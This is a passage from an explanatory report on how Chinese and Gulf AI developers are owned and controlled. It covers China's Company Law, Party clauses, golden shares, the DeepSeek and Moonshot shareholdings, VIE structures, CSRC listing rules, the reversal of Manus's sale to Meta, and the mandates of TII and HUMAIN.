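The *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2023) has been in force since July 2024. It governs companies formed in mainland China, including the operating companies of DeepSeek and Moonshot, but not parent companies registered abroad.

| Article | What it provides | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | The Party sets up an organisation in the company under its own constitution, and the company provides the "necessary conditions" | Duty |
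| 20, first part | The company fully considers employees, consumers, the environment and other public interests | Duty, with no stated remedy |
| 20, second part | Companies support public welfare and publish social responsibility reports | Encouragement |
| 68 and 120 | A company with 300 or more employees has an employee on its board, unless employees already sit on its board of supervisors | Duty |
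| 144 | A joint stock company may issue shares with more or fewer votes, but only before it offers shares to the public | Permission |
| 170 | In companies that the state owns or controls, the Party organisation plays a leading role and discusses major business decisions | Duty |
| 189 | Shareholders may sue directors on the company's behalf | Right |

Article 20 requires companies to consider a list of interests similar to the one that Canadian law makes optional. The list includes "other public interests", which is broad enough to cover the danger that an AI model poses to strangers. But the article does not specify who can sue or set any penalty, and a board that discussed the danger and released the model anyway could say it had considered the risk. The 2005 version of the statute already required companies to bear social responsibility. It is unclear whether any court has enforced article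 20 on its own, so it is not a reliable way to protect a mission.

Article 191 is more useful to an outsider. If a director or senior executive harms someone in the course of their job, the company must pay compensation, and so must the individual if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. If Larkfield were a limited company in Hangzhou and its model helped someone attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the directors who had ignored the safety team's warning. It could sue only after the attack, and it would have to prove that the directors were at fault and caused the harm.

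Shareholders can act earlier if the mission is in the articles. Under article 26, they have 60 days to ask a court to cancel a board resolution whose content breaches the articles. If Larkfield's articles required outside testing and the board resolved to release an untested model, a shareholder with a single share could ask a court to cancel the resolution. If a founder released the model without a board resolution, there would be no resolution to cancel, and no court can recall weights that have been published.

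A claim for damages under article 189 takes longer. The shareholder normally has to ask the board of supervisors to sue first, and can sue if the board refuses or does nothing for 30 days. Any shareholder of a limited company can use this procedure. In a joint stock company, the form that a listed company must take, shareholders must have held at least 1% of the shares for at least 180 days.

The board of supervisors is weaker than a German supervisory board. It monitors the directors and can propose their removal, but it doesn't appoint them. Employees elect at least a third of its members. A company can replace the board of supervisors with an audit committee of directors. If a company with 300 or more employees does so, it must put at least one employee on the main board, who can question a release but can't stop it alone.

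Changing a limited company's articles takes two thirds of all the votes. Votes are proportional to capital by default, but the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress let limited companies set a different rule in their articles, so a 20% stake can carry no votes or most of them. The statute requires the registry to publish shareholders' names, the registered capital and the business scope, but not the articles, which anyone can read in Britain. An outsider can therefore usually see who owns shares in a private Chinese developer but has to infer who controls it.

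### What a Party organisation can do in a private company

The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever at least three full members work, so most sizeable companies qualify. In a private company, the organisation is supposed to carry out Party policy, guide and supervise the company's compliance with the law, and lead the trade union. Neither the Party's constitution nor the Company Law gives it a veto over the board's decisions. Article 170 of the Company Law does not apply to a private company in which the state has a small stake.

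A company can give its Party organisation more power through its articles. In 2015 the Party began a campaign to write its role into the articles of state-owned companies, and in 2017 the agency that holds the state's shares published model clauses. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?*, searched the filings of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for such clauses. By the end of 2018, about 10% of the state-owned companies had not adopted any, although the policy was mandatory for them, while nearly 6% of the private companies had adopted some without being required to.

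The wording of the clauses matters more than the count. The table gives the share of companies with each clause, among those that had adopted at least one.

| Clause in the articles | State-owned adopters | Private adopters |
|---|---|---|
| The company has a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| The company pays for Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| The board consults the Party committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
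| Management consults it too | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| The chairman is also Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

About 53 private companies, roughly 2% of the listed private companies in the study, therefore required their boards to consult the Party committee first. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that most private adopters were signalling loyalty without giving the Party a formal role in running the business. Adopters were also more likely to have a director or chief executive who had held a fairly senior government or Party post.

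Shareholders could sometimes resist. Tianjin Real Estate Development, a state-owned company, failed to win the required two-thirds vote for its Party clauses in January 2017. The agency then suspended such votes at companies where the state held less than two thirds of the shares. Tianjin Real Estate's clauses passed almost unanimously that May.

These figures are a minimum for today. In December 2019, a year after the data end, the Party's leadership called on private companies to build up Party organisations too. The study also left out unlisted companies, and none of the five Chinese model developers discussed here existed during the period it covers. If DeepSeek lists in Shanghai as planned, it will come under the securities regulator's governance code. According to the shareholder adviser Glass Lewis, the code's 2018 revision requires listed companies to have Party organisations, but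 requires only state-controlled ones to write Party work into their articles.

The Party can also influence a company through people who hold senior jobs there. Zhang Fuping, for example, was both Party secretary and editor-in-chief of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That combination may be less common at AI developers. WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese corporate records, counted seven Party members among 52 leading figures in Chinese AI on a list from February 2025, and only one of the seven was a chief executive. But such a list might miss Party secretaries who are not well known, and a Party committee with no formal power can still report to powerful officials.

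### Special management shares

A special management share, or golden share, is a small state holding, often 1%, that carries board or veto rights. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024) traces the idea to a 2013 proposal by Xi Jinping for media companies to attract private and foreign money while the state kept some control. In May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, extended the system to online news services.

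Chinese company records do not label these shares, so an analyst looks for a stake of about 1%, a state body behind the shareholder and a new director with no earlier connection to the company.

| Company | What corporate records show | What the press reported or Sayari inferred |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | A company partly owned by the regulator's fund took 1% of Beijing Douyin in April 2021, and Wu Shugang became a director | The charter gives Wu a say over strategy, investment, mergers and profits, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay |
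| Alibaba | The regulator's fund took 1% of a Guangzhou subsidiary in January 2023, and Zhou Mo became a director | Zhou shares a name with an official at the regulator, and the stake was meant to tighten control over a video site and a web browser |
| Tencent | A related fund bought a stake in Shenzhen Yayue Technology in October 2023 | The fund's managers have links to the regulator, but no specific rights are documented |
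| Kuaishou, a video platform | Beijing's state broadcaster took 1% of a subsidiary in late 2022, and a new director arrived | The director shares a name with a former executive in the broadcaster's group, while Kuaishou denied that the broadcaster had a veto |

Only the ByteDance row describes actual powers, and the evidence for them is press accounts of the charter. According to those accounts, Wu has "a say" over strategy, which could mean a veto or one vote among several. Kuaishou's denial suggests that the rights attached to a 1% stake vary between companies, so the rights at one company are a poor guide to those at another.

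ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all build AI models, so some model developers already have a special management share in their groups. But the stakes are in particular subsidiaries, and the documented concern was control of media content. A right to approve Beijing Douyin's strategy covers a model only if that company develops or sells it. Sayari names no independent model developer. A state fund holds shares in DeepSeek, but nobody has reported that they carry a veto or a reserved board seat, so calling them special management shares would be a guess.

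### DeepSeek's first round: a 0.28% stake

Until 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his hedge fund financed the company. Liang held nearly 90% of it before its first outside funding round in June, according to Wall Street Journal reporting carried by Mint.

The round raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in about 20 billion himself, the technology group Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Reuters relayed a report by The Information that commercial investors had to put their money into a limited partnership managed by Liang rather than into DeepSeek itself. They got no votes and agreed not to sell for five years. The only exception was the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly, kept its votes and did not have to hold its stake for five years. Reuters could not verify these terms, though later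 Chinese reports agree on the voting rights.

郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, puts the fund's investment at about 980 million yuan. An investor's stake is the money invested divided by the company's value after the round:

0.98 billion ÷ 350 billion = 0.28%

The stake is tiny whichever valuation is used. WireScreen calculated it as 0.28% from filed shareholdings, which implies a valuation of 350 billion yuan, though no report gives that figure. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) cites a valuation of about 330 billion yuan, which would make the stake 0.30%. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who put the valuation at about 400 billion yuan, which would make the stake 0.25%.

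The fund has too few votes to block anything. Stopping a change to the articles would take more than a third of the votes. But as a direct shareholder, it has rights that an investor in the partnership lacks. Under article 57, it can copy DeepSeek's articles, the minutes of its shareholders' meetings and its board's resolutions, and can ask to see the accounting books. It can also use articles 26 and 189 in its own name. Commercial investors in the later round received little information about DeepSeek and found almost no room to negotiate, 杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*. China's partnership law lets limited partners sue on the partnership's behalf if its manager fails to act, but they would first have to find out that something was wrong.

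### The second round: more state money, hardly any more votes

DeepSeek raised roughly twice as much in October 2026. Chinese media put the total at about 105.5 billion yuan and the valuation at 615.5 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had not published details by 20 November. By then, however, the corporate register showed the result.

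| | After the June round | After the October round |
|---|---|---|
| Registered capital | 16.447 million yuan | 19.919 million yuan |
| Liang's economic interest | 81.6% | About 67.4% |
| National AI fund's stake | 0.28% | About 0.23%, if it bought nothing more |
| New investors' votes | None, except the fund's | None, as reported |

The last figure for the fund follows from the increase in registered capital, which dilutes an unchanged holding from 0.28% to 0.28% × 16.447 / 19.919. The same calculation puts Liang's share at 67.4%, down from 81.6%, which matches the estimate in IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*.

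A new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, now holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, and 31 outside investors hold almost all of the partnership. Tencent and CATL each have 9.57% of it, or about 1.65% of DeepSeek. The partnership's manager, a company that Liang owns 99% of, exercises the partnership's votes, though it has only 0.0001% of the capital, apparently about 5,000 yuan. Liang's 67.4% therefore understates his control. On the reported terms, he directs more than 99% of DeepSeek's votes.

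The new registered capital of 3.471 million yuan is 17.43% of the enlarged total. The partnership received all of it except a stake of about 0.16% in DeepSeek, worth roughly 1 billion yuan at the round's valuation. Press accounts of the register do not name the holder of that stake. If it was the national fund, the fund's total stake rose to about 0.39%. If it was another investor, the fund may no longer have the only outside vote.

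According to 刘, state investors provided 27% of the money in the second round. That is about 28.5 billion yuan, or 4.6% of DeepSeek. The telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom are partners in Hangzhou Chengyan. So the state's economic interest rose from 0.28% to nearly 5% within months, while its known share of the votes fell slightly. 杨 adds that at least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

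Liang told investors before the June round that DeepSeek would keep pursuing artificial general intelligence and developing open-source technology. Some investors have since pressed for more ways to charge users. Under the reported terms, investors cannot outvote him, and they cannot hold him to the promise unless their contracts include it. With more than two thirds of the votes, he could also remove any such purpose from the articles, if they contain one, so DeepSeek's openness depends on him continuing to want it.

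A listing would replace many of these inferences with published facts. DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, where its prospectus would have to describe its articles and who controls it. The company would also have to become a joint stock company. Any shares with extra votes would have to exist before the offering, and under article 144 each would carry only one vote in elections to the board of supervisors or the audit committee.

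### Moonshot's eighteen government bodies

The national fund's stake in DeepSeek is easy to find because the fund invested directly. Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, including its founder Yang Zhilin with 51.8%, Tencent and several investment funds. None is a government body, but WireScreen traced each one to its ultimate owners and found eighteen government bodies with a combined 18.1%.

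Analysts calculate a look-through holding by multiplying the stakes along the chain of ownership. If a fund owns 12% of Moonshot and a city supplied a quarter of the fund's money, the city's look-through holding is 3%. The largest actual holding is the national pension fund's, at 7.4%, followed by that of Shenzhen's finance bureau, at 2.7%. Thirteen of the eighteen holders have 0.6% or less each. WireScreen lists state enterprises (4.5%) and government guidance funds (3.6%) separately from the 18.1% total, so that total is only one possible measure of the state's stake in Moonshot.

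The 18.1% measures money rather than votes. An investor in a fund usually leaves the fund's manager to vote the shares, so the national pension fund may have no more say over Moonshot than a saver has over the companies in a pension plan. A pension fund, a finance bureau and a district office may also want different things. Even if all eighteen could vote together, 18.1% would be too little to block a change to the articles. If votes follow capital, Yang has more than half but less than the two thirds required to change the articles, so unlike Liang he needs the support of some of his investors. The calculation also covers only the Beijing company, and a parent abroad may divide control differently.

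But fund managers are not always independent of the state. Lin and Puchniak argue in *Institutional Investors in China* that researchers have overlooked the Party's role as the architect and direct or indirect controller of Chinese institutional investors. If officials can tell a fund's manager how to vote, the layers between a city and Moonshot hide influence without removing it. The percentages don't show who manages each fund or who appoints that manager, which one would need to know to tell whether officials have this power.

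### Command, or one signal among several

On one reading, a state share lets the government direct the company. Beijing Douyin is the best evidence, because a 1% holder reportedly gained a say over strategy and top executives. A state investor can also pass what it learns to officials, who may then act without using the share. The national fund's stake in DeepSeek fits this reading in one respect, because the fund obtained rights that Tencent could not get for ten times the money.

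The rest of the DeepSeek story suggests that shares are not the state's main way of controlling the company. The state fund had at one point planned to lead the June round, according to Mint, but it ended up putting in about 2% of the money raised. In October, other state investors accepted the same non-voting terms as everyone else, and the state let Liang keep nearly all the votes.

On the other reading, a state share is one sign of the state's interest, and officials have stronger powers that do not depend on ownership. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. They did not need a shareholders'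 vote, and a founder with every vote could not have stopped them. Lin and Milhaupt reach a similar view from the Party clauses, arguing that the state has less control over its own companies, and more over private ones, than outsiders assume, because every large company needs the Party's goodwill to grow.

The second reading explains more of what is known about AI developers. It also makes a low state holding poor evidence of independence. Liang's votes protect DeepSeek's open releases from Tencent, but not from a regulator who decides that a model's weights should stay secret. That regulator could also stop a dangerous release faster than any shareholder could, but would be enforcing the government's view of the danger, which may have little to do with the purpose the founder chose.

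Evidence of a written veto, a reserved board seat or a serving official among the directors would strengthen the case that the state commands a particular developer. A rise in the state's look-through holding from 5% to 10% would strengthen it only if votes came with the increase.

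## Tracing control through offshore parents and contracts

Government bodies and Moonshot's founder hold their stakes in a Beijing company. Foreign investors usually put their money into a parent abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, and WireScreen points out that such a parent files nothing in China. A purpose in the parent's articles binds the parent, but a Chinese company in which the parent has no shares may hold the licences, employ the researchers and own the models. Judging how firmly such a developer is bound requires knowing what connects the two companies.

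### Drawing the two structures

Suppose Larkfield's founder had started in Beijing and wanted dollars from a foreign venture fund. In a red-chip group held through shares, the founder would build a chain of companies:

1. The founder registers Larkfield Cayman, keeps 60% of it and sells 40% to the fund.
2. Larkfield Cayman owns all of Larkfield Hong Kong, which can reduce the tax on dividends leaving the mainland.
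3. Larkfield Hong Kong owns all of Larkfield Technology, a mainland company that employs the researchers and owns the models.

The Cayman board controls Larkfield Technology through the parent company's shares in it. But Larkfield Technology is foreign-owned, so Chinese law may bar it from holding the licence for a public chatbot. In that case, the founder, a Chinese citizen, can set up Larkfield Beijing, own all its shares and obtain the licence. Larkfield Beijing is a variable interest entity, or VIE, because the group controls it only through contracts between Larkfield Technology, Larkfield Beijing and the founder.

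| Contract | What it provides | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Service agreement | Larkfield Beijing buys technology and advice from Larkfield Technology, for a fee that takes most of its profit | Dividends |
| Voting proxy | Larkfield Technology casts the founder's votes in Larkfield Beijing | A shareholder's votes on directors and the articles |
| Purchase option | Larkfield Technology can buy the founder's shares, or name a buyer, at the lowest price the law allows | An owner's power to decide who gets the shares |
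| Share pledge | The founder's shares are security for the other promises | An owner's protection against a sale behind its back |
| Loan | Larkfield Technology lends the founder the capital for Larkfield Beijing | An owner's own investment |

The name comes from American accounting rules, which require a parent to include in its accounts a business that it controls and profits from, even if it owns no shares in that business. An investor who reads only the accounts could therefore think that the group owns Larkfield Beijing.

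These contracts exist because of limits on foreign ownership. China's early internet companies needed foreign venture capital but could not give foreigners shares in a telecoms business. Sina's Nasdaq listing in 2000 showed that contracts could get round this restriction. China now generally caps foreign ownership of value-added telecoms services, which include many commercial websites and apps, at 50%, with exceptions for some cities and services. It bans foreign investment in online news and publishing. An AI developer that sells software only to factories may not need a restricted licence, and so may not need a VIE.

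### What the foreign fund owns

The fund owns 40% of Larkfield Cayman. It can vote there and sue under Cayman law. But it is not a shareholder in Larkfield Beijing, so it cannot use the Chinese Company Law to inspect Larkfield Beijing's records or challenge its board's resolutions.

The structure also gives the founder a reason to break the contracts. If Larkfield Beijing earns 100 million yuan and pays it all to the group as fees, the founder's 60% stake in the parent is worth 60 million of that, ignoring tax. A founder who stops the fees keeps the full 100 million, a gain of 40 million. If later funding rounds cut the founder's stake in the parent to 20%, the gain doubles to 80 million.

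Larkfield Cayman's board would have to order Larkfield Technology to enforce the contracts, and a founder with 60% of the votes chooses that board. Even with a new board, the group would probably have to go to arbitration in China, ask a Chinese court to enforce the award and then get the registry to record a new owner. A parent that owns shares instead of relying on contracts can still have trouble changing the registry's records. In June 2020 the board of Arm's Chinese joint venture voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, but he kept control for almost two years because he held the company's official seal and was still its registered legal representative.

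China's Supreme People's Court has ruled both ways on arrangements that resemble a VIE. In 2012 it voided a deal in which a Hong Kong company, Chinachem, had used a mainland company to hold shares in a Chinese bank, because the deal evaded limits on foreign investment. In 2016 it upheld the sale of a school to Ambow, an education group with a VIE. The seller wanted to cancel the sale and argued that it disguised foreign investment, but the court found that the sale broke no mandatory national rule of the kind that makes a contract void. The court did not rule in either case on a parent's contracts with its own nominee shareholder, so a fund that relies on such contracts still depends on the government's tolerance.

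A safety rule that appears in only one company's articles can be undermined through the other company. If Larkfield's rule is only in the Cayman articles, the founder can release a model through Larkfield Beijing, and the parent must then enforce contracts in China to stop the release. If the rule is only in Larkfield Beijing's articles, the parent can use its voting proxy to delete it. A cautious founder might refuse the parent's orders to release a dangerous model and would be hard to remove in practice, but the refusal would probably breach the contracts. It is safer to put the same rule in both companies' articles and exclude changes to it from the proxy.

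### Alipay, 2011

Alibaba's loss of Alipay, its online payment business, is the best-known failure of control by contract. Yahoo owned about 43% of Alibaba and SoftBank about 30%. In 2010 China's central bank began to require licences for payment companies and postponed the rules for foreign-owned ones. By August of that year Alibaba had moved all of Alipay's shares to a Chinese company controlled by Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, but kept control of Alipay through contracts. In early 2011 Alibaba's management ended those contracts.

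Yahoo said it had not learned of either step until 31 March 2011. Alibaba replied that its board had discussed the share transfer in 2009. Ma argued that the central bank would not license a business under foreign control of any kind, and that losing Alipay's licence would have crippled Alibaba's online shops. That was a serious risk, but Tencent's payment service, whose parent was a Cayman company, received a licence at the same time as Alipay.

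In July 2011 the parties agreed that Alibaba would receive fees from Alipay, plus 37.5% of Alipay's value on a listing or sale, with a minimum of $2 billion and a maximum of $6 billion. The agreement compensated the investors but did not give them control of Alipay. Ma ran the company that was giving up the contracts and controlled the company that benefited, so the people best placed to enforce the contracts had no wish to. An AI developer's mission would be just as exposed if one founder both ran the parent and owned the licensed business.

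### From filing to refusal

Until March 2023, a Chinese business with an offshore parent could usually list abroad without approval from the China Securities Regulatory Commission. When the commission published draft rules in December 2021, it promised that variable interest entities (VIEs) that complied with Chinese law could list abroad after filing documents, and that it would not turn filing into an approval process, according to HK01's *中證監﹕VIE架構企業如滿足合規要求 備案後可赴境外上市*. The final rules took effect on 31 March 2023. They cover an offshore company, even one registered in the Cayman Islands, if mainland businesses account for at least half of its revenue, profit or assets and its operations or managers are mainly in China.

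Filing has since become much more like approval. On 17 March 2026 the CSRC confirmed that it had told some red-chip companies to unwind their structures, as CNA's *China restricts some overseas-incorporated firms from Hong Kong IPOs* reports. The CSRC said it examined whether a red-chip structure was necessary and compliant, especially if the company had built it after the 2023 rules took effect. It also cited opaque shareholdings. According to sources in Zawya's *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny*, another reason was the state planning agency's concern about insufficient oversight of how such companies used the money they raised.

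In June the CSRC approved a Hong Kong listing by Momenta, a self-driving company with a Cayman parent, so the instruction was not a complete ban. Qi (2026) reports in *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown* that it was the first such approval in more than four months. Other red-chip companies had been urged to issue H shares instead, which are Hong Kong-traded shares in a mainland company.

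In November the regulator went further and told law firm representatives that red-chip companies established after the 2023 rules must move their legal home to China before they list anywhere outside the mainland, according to people cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026). The guidance is confidential, so its exact wording is unknown. As reported, it covers parents that exercise control through shares as well as those that do so through contracts. It does not stop mainland companies from listing in Hong Kong, remove those already listed there, or forbid a private developer to keep its Cayman parent.

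It is less clear what happens to an older business that added its offshore parent after 2023, because the March statement refers to the age of the structure and the November reports refer to the age of the company. Older red chips are not assured of approval either. The CSRC had approved only six red-chip listings in Hong Kong in 2026 by the time of the report, compared with 50 in 2025.

### Four developers, two kinds of parent

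| Developer | Company at the top | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Chinese company | Listed in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Cayman company | Listed in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026 |
| StepFun | Chinese company, after a conversion in April 2026 | Private |
| Moonshot | Moving from a Cayman company to a Chinese one | Private |

StepFun had a clear reason to move to a mainland structure early. The Standard reports that, according to Reuters' sources, StepFun considered such a structure more appropriate because state investors backed it heavily. WireScreen dates the end of StepFun's two-layer structure to April 2026, when it became a joint stock company. In November AsiaOne still described StepFun as working on the move, perhaps because becoming a joint stock company is quicker than transferring every offshore investor.

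Moonshot resisted for longer. It had sought an exemption to keep its VIE, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). In May it told shareholders by email that it would start dismantling the offshore structure. Its mainland company became a joint stock company on 29 July, according to KrASIA, which cites the corporate register.

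Moving Moonshot's investors out of its Cayman parent is harder than moving the company itself. wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden* relays a Wall Street Journal report from November that Moonshot was close to completing the move. It would buy back investors' shares in the Cayman parent, and they could put the money into the Chinese company instead. 凤凰网's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026) explains that they had invested at different times, in different currencies and with different arrangements for selling, so a single exchange rate between old and new shares may not satisfy everyone. The article adds that investors may still be able to deal in dollars through an entity outside the mainland. Teleborsa's *Moonshot AI prepara l'IPO a Hong Kong* (2026) cites an earlier Bloomberg report, from May, of plans for a joint venture that would let foreign investors keep their stakes. If the joint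 venture needs a telecoms licence that caps foreign ownership, though, their direct stakes will have to stay within the cap.

This restructuring will make Moonshot's current ownership figures out of date. If investors from the Cayman parent received 40% of the enlarged Chinese company, the government bodies' stake would fall from 18.1% to 10.9%, and the founder's from 51.8% to 31.1% unless he also brought in shares he held offshore. The founder's 51.8% may already be a poor guide to control, because a VIE's founder can remain the registered owner of shares after signing away the votes and profits attached to them.

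A restructuring also gives shareholders a chance to add a mission, but any purpose in Moonshot's Cayman articles would disappear with the parent unless shareholders copied it into the Chinese company's articles. Investors lose some flexibility, because exchange controls make it harder to take money out of China and investors may have to hold their shares for 12 months after a listing. They may ask for vetoes in return, and a veto over company spending could affect safety research.

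Zhipu avoided this transfer because its parent company was already Chinese. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025) reports that Zhipu had prepared to list on the mainland before it considered Hong Kong. China's Company Law governs the parent, so its shareholders can challenge a board resolution that breaches the articles. MiniMax's shareholders must base claims against its parent on Cayman law and the Hong Kong listing rules.

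Zhipu is a joint stock company, a form that leaves fewer gaps between shareholders and the business, but this helps protect a mission only if the company's articles contain one. According to its prospectus, eight shareholders acting together control 30.2% of Zhipu. Changing the articles takes two thirds of the votes at a meeting, so these shareholders could block a change if turnout was below about 90%, but could pass one alone only if turnout was about 45% or lower.

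A developer with a Chinese parent is also subject to the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC). Chinese regulators treat a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one, so every mainland company needs their approval to list there (Fortune, 2026). AsiaOne reports that approvals for AI companies have slowed since September.

### Manus and the limits of moving abroad

Manus makes an AI agent that runs on other companies' language models and carries out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. Manus's parent, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022. After raising $75 million in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark, Manus closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved its operations to Singapore, where the parent reincorporated. People familiar with the move told Reuters that Manus had not asked for Chinese approval, according to Business Standard.

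Meta bought the company on 29 December 2025 for a reported $2 billion or more. In January China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. Regulators summoned two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the state planning agency announced, without publishing detailed reasons, that the office reviewing the security of foreign investments had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

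Meta said the deal had complied with the law, but it began to separate the businesses. By June it had stopped sharing data with Manus and blocked the start-up's employees from its internal systems, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione*. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that Manus gave some users time to copy data they had created since the sale, then deleted it. Manus formally became independent again on 1 September, with the founders still in charge.

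Manus's incorporation in Singapore determined which company law applied to it, but China could still exercise authority over its founders and its sale. Carl Li, a partner at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, concluded that regulators may also consider where the technology originated, where the core research took place, the founders' nationality and location, and how the company moved offshore. Ben Chester Cheong, a law lecturer in Singapore, expects Chinese companies to keep moving there, but thinks they will have to show that management, research and data have really moved and that they obtained any approvals they needed.

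The case supports both of them, because Manus had moved much of its business but reportedly skipped the approvals. It is weaker evidence about a company that has no history in China or whose founders stay out of the country. Authorities had unusual leverage once two founders were in Beijing.

The order also resembles the protection that DeepMind's founders wanted, because it took a start-up back from a large American buyer. But China acted to protect its own security, not Manus's purpose, and could use the same power to stop a founder from selling a laboratory to a foreign foundation with a strict safety mission.

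### How to read a structure chart

A prospectus usually contains a chart of the group, with solid lines for shareholdings and dotted lines for contracts. For a private developer, researchers have to draw the chart themselves from several registers.

1. Find the company that provides the model. Chinese websites display a registration number that leads to its legal name, and the internet regulator publishes lists of registered generative AI services. Check whether the same company holds the telecoms licence, employs the researchers and owns the weights.
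2. Look up that company's register. Note its shareholders, its legal representative and any pledge of shares. If the founder has pledged all their shares to a foreign-owned company, the business is probably a VIE.
3. Follow the shareholders upwards until you reach people, governments or listed companies. Mark each link as shares or contracts, and do not multiply percentages across a contract as if it were a shareholding.
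4. Read the parent's articles and count its votes. The Cayman register will not supply the articles of a private company, so an investor or employee has to ask for them.
5. Read the contracts, starting with who can end them and whether the same person signs for both sides. Check whether the voting proxy covers changes to the Chinese company's articles, and which court or arbitrator hears disputes.
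6. List the approvals needed to change the structure. An overseas listing needs the CSRC, a foreign purchase may need a security review, and technology leaving China may need an export licence. Founders who hold shares offshore also have to register with the foreign exchange authorities under a rule called Circular 37, one of the areas that China Briefing's *China ODI Regulations 2026* (2026) connects with this year's outbound-investment rules.
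7. Find out where the founders, researchers and computers are. If a court in one country orders the parent to withhold a model, someone in another country still has to obey.

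## Reading the mandate of a state-owned or state-sponsored developer

China undid the sale of Manus without owning a share in the company. Governments can also set a developer's purpose from the start by founding or owning it, funding its research, or buying a small stake. How firmly such a mandate binds the developer depends on which document contains it and who can rewrite it.

### Four kinds of mandate

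| How the state sets the purpose | Where the mandate is written | Who can change it | Who outside government can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statute or decree | The law, usually in an official gazette | The legislature or ruler, and ministers if the law lets them | People whom the courts allow to challenge a public body, which in some countries means almost nobody |
| Ownership with board appointments | The company's articles, and sometimes unpublished instructions | The state, if it has enough votes | Other shareholders, if there are any |
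| Grant agreement | A contract and its schedules | The funder and the recipient together, or the funder alone when the grant ends | Usually nobody, unless the contract gives a third party that right |
| Minority stake through a fund | The fund's own rules, and any agreement with the company | The government for the fund, the controlling shareholders for the company | Other shareholders, but only for what is in the company's articles |

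Many developers have a mandate from more than one source. A laboratory founded by statute may also depend on a yearly grant, and the grant may influence its research more than the statute does.

### The Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi makes the Falcon language models. In its licence for one of them (TII, 2024), it identifies itself as a "Sole Proprietorship L.L.C.", a limited company with one owner. The institute is the research arm of a public body, the Advanced Technology Research Council, so its mandate begins with the law that created the council.

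That law, No. 14 of 2020, appears in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020). Under the law, the council's functions are to set research priorities in line with the government's aspirations, fund research, and found companies and laboratories. The law covers commercial and academic research. As issued, it does not require anyone to publish a model or test it for danger, and it gives outsiders no way to enforce the council's functions.

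The Executive Council, which is roughly the emirate's cabinet, has most of the power. It approves the research council's strategy and budget and receives quarterly reports. Its chairman appoints the board for renewable three-year terms. It can also add, delete or transfer the research council's functions without a new law, so the statute protects the mandate from the institute's managers but not from the government.

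The institute has changed how openly it releases its models several times. The first Falcon licence (TII, 2023) required royalties from commercial users. In *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), TII announced on 31 May that anyone could use the model free of charge under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In September 2023 the institute released a larger model, Falcon 180B, but companies needed separate permission to offer it as a hosted service.

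People who have already downloaded a model are better protected than people waiting for the next one. The licence for Falcon 2 11B, from May 2024, grants an irrevocable right to copy and adapt the model. But users must follow an acceptable use policy, and TII can narrow the right by updating that policy.

TII also launched the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit for open-source AI, and promised it $300 million. If the foundation's articles restrict the money to open models, they could protect openness better than the 2020 law does.

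### HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN builds data centres and AI models, including an Arabic language model called ALLaM. Its publicly announced mandate comes from a press release by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, titled *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025). According to the release, HUMAIN will operate and invest throughout the AI industry, attract investment and "achieve national AI aspirations". The release does not commit HUMAIN to publishing model weights. HUMAIN's articles would show whether any of this mandate binds its managers.

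Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs HUMAIN. PIF's *Our Leadership* also lists him as the fund's chairman and prime minister of Saudi Arabia. An outsider who thought HUMAIN had abandoned its purpose would therefore find the same person leading the company, its majority owner and the government.

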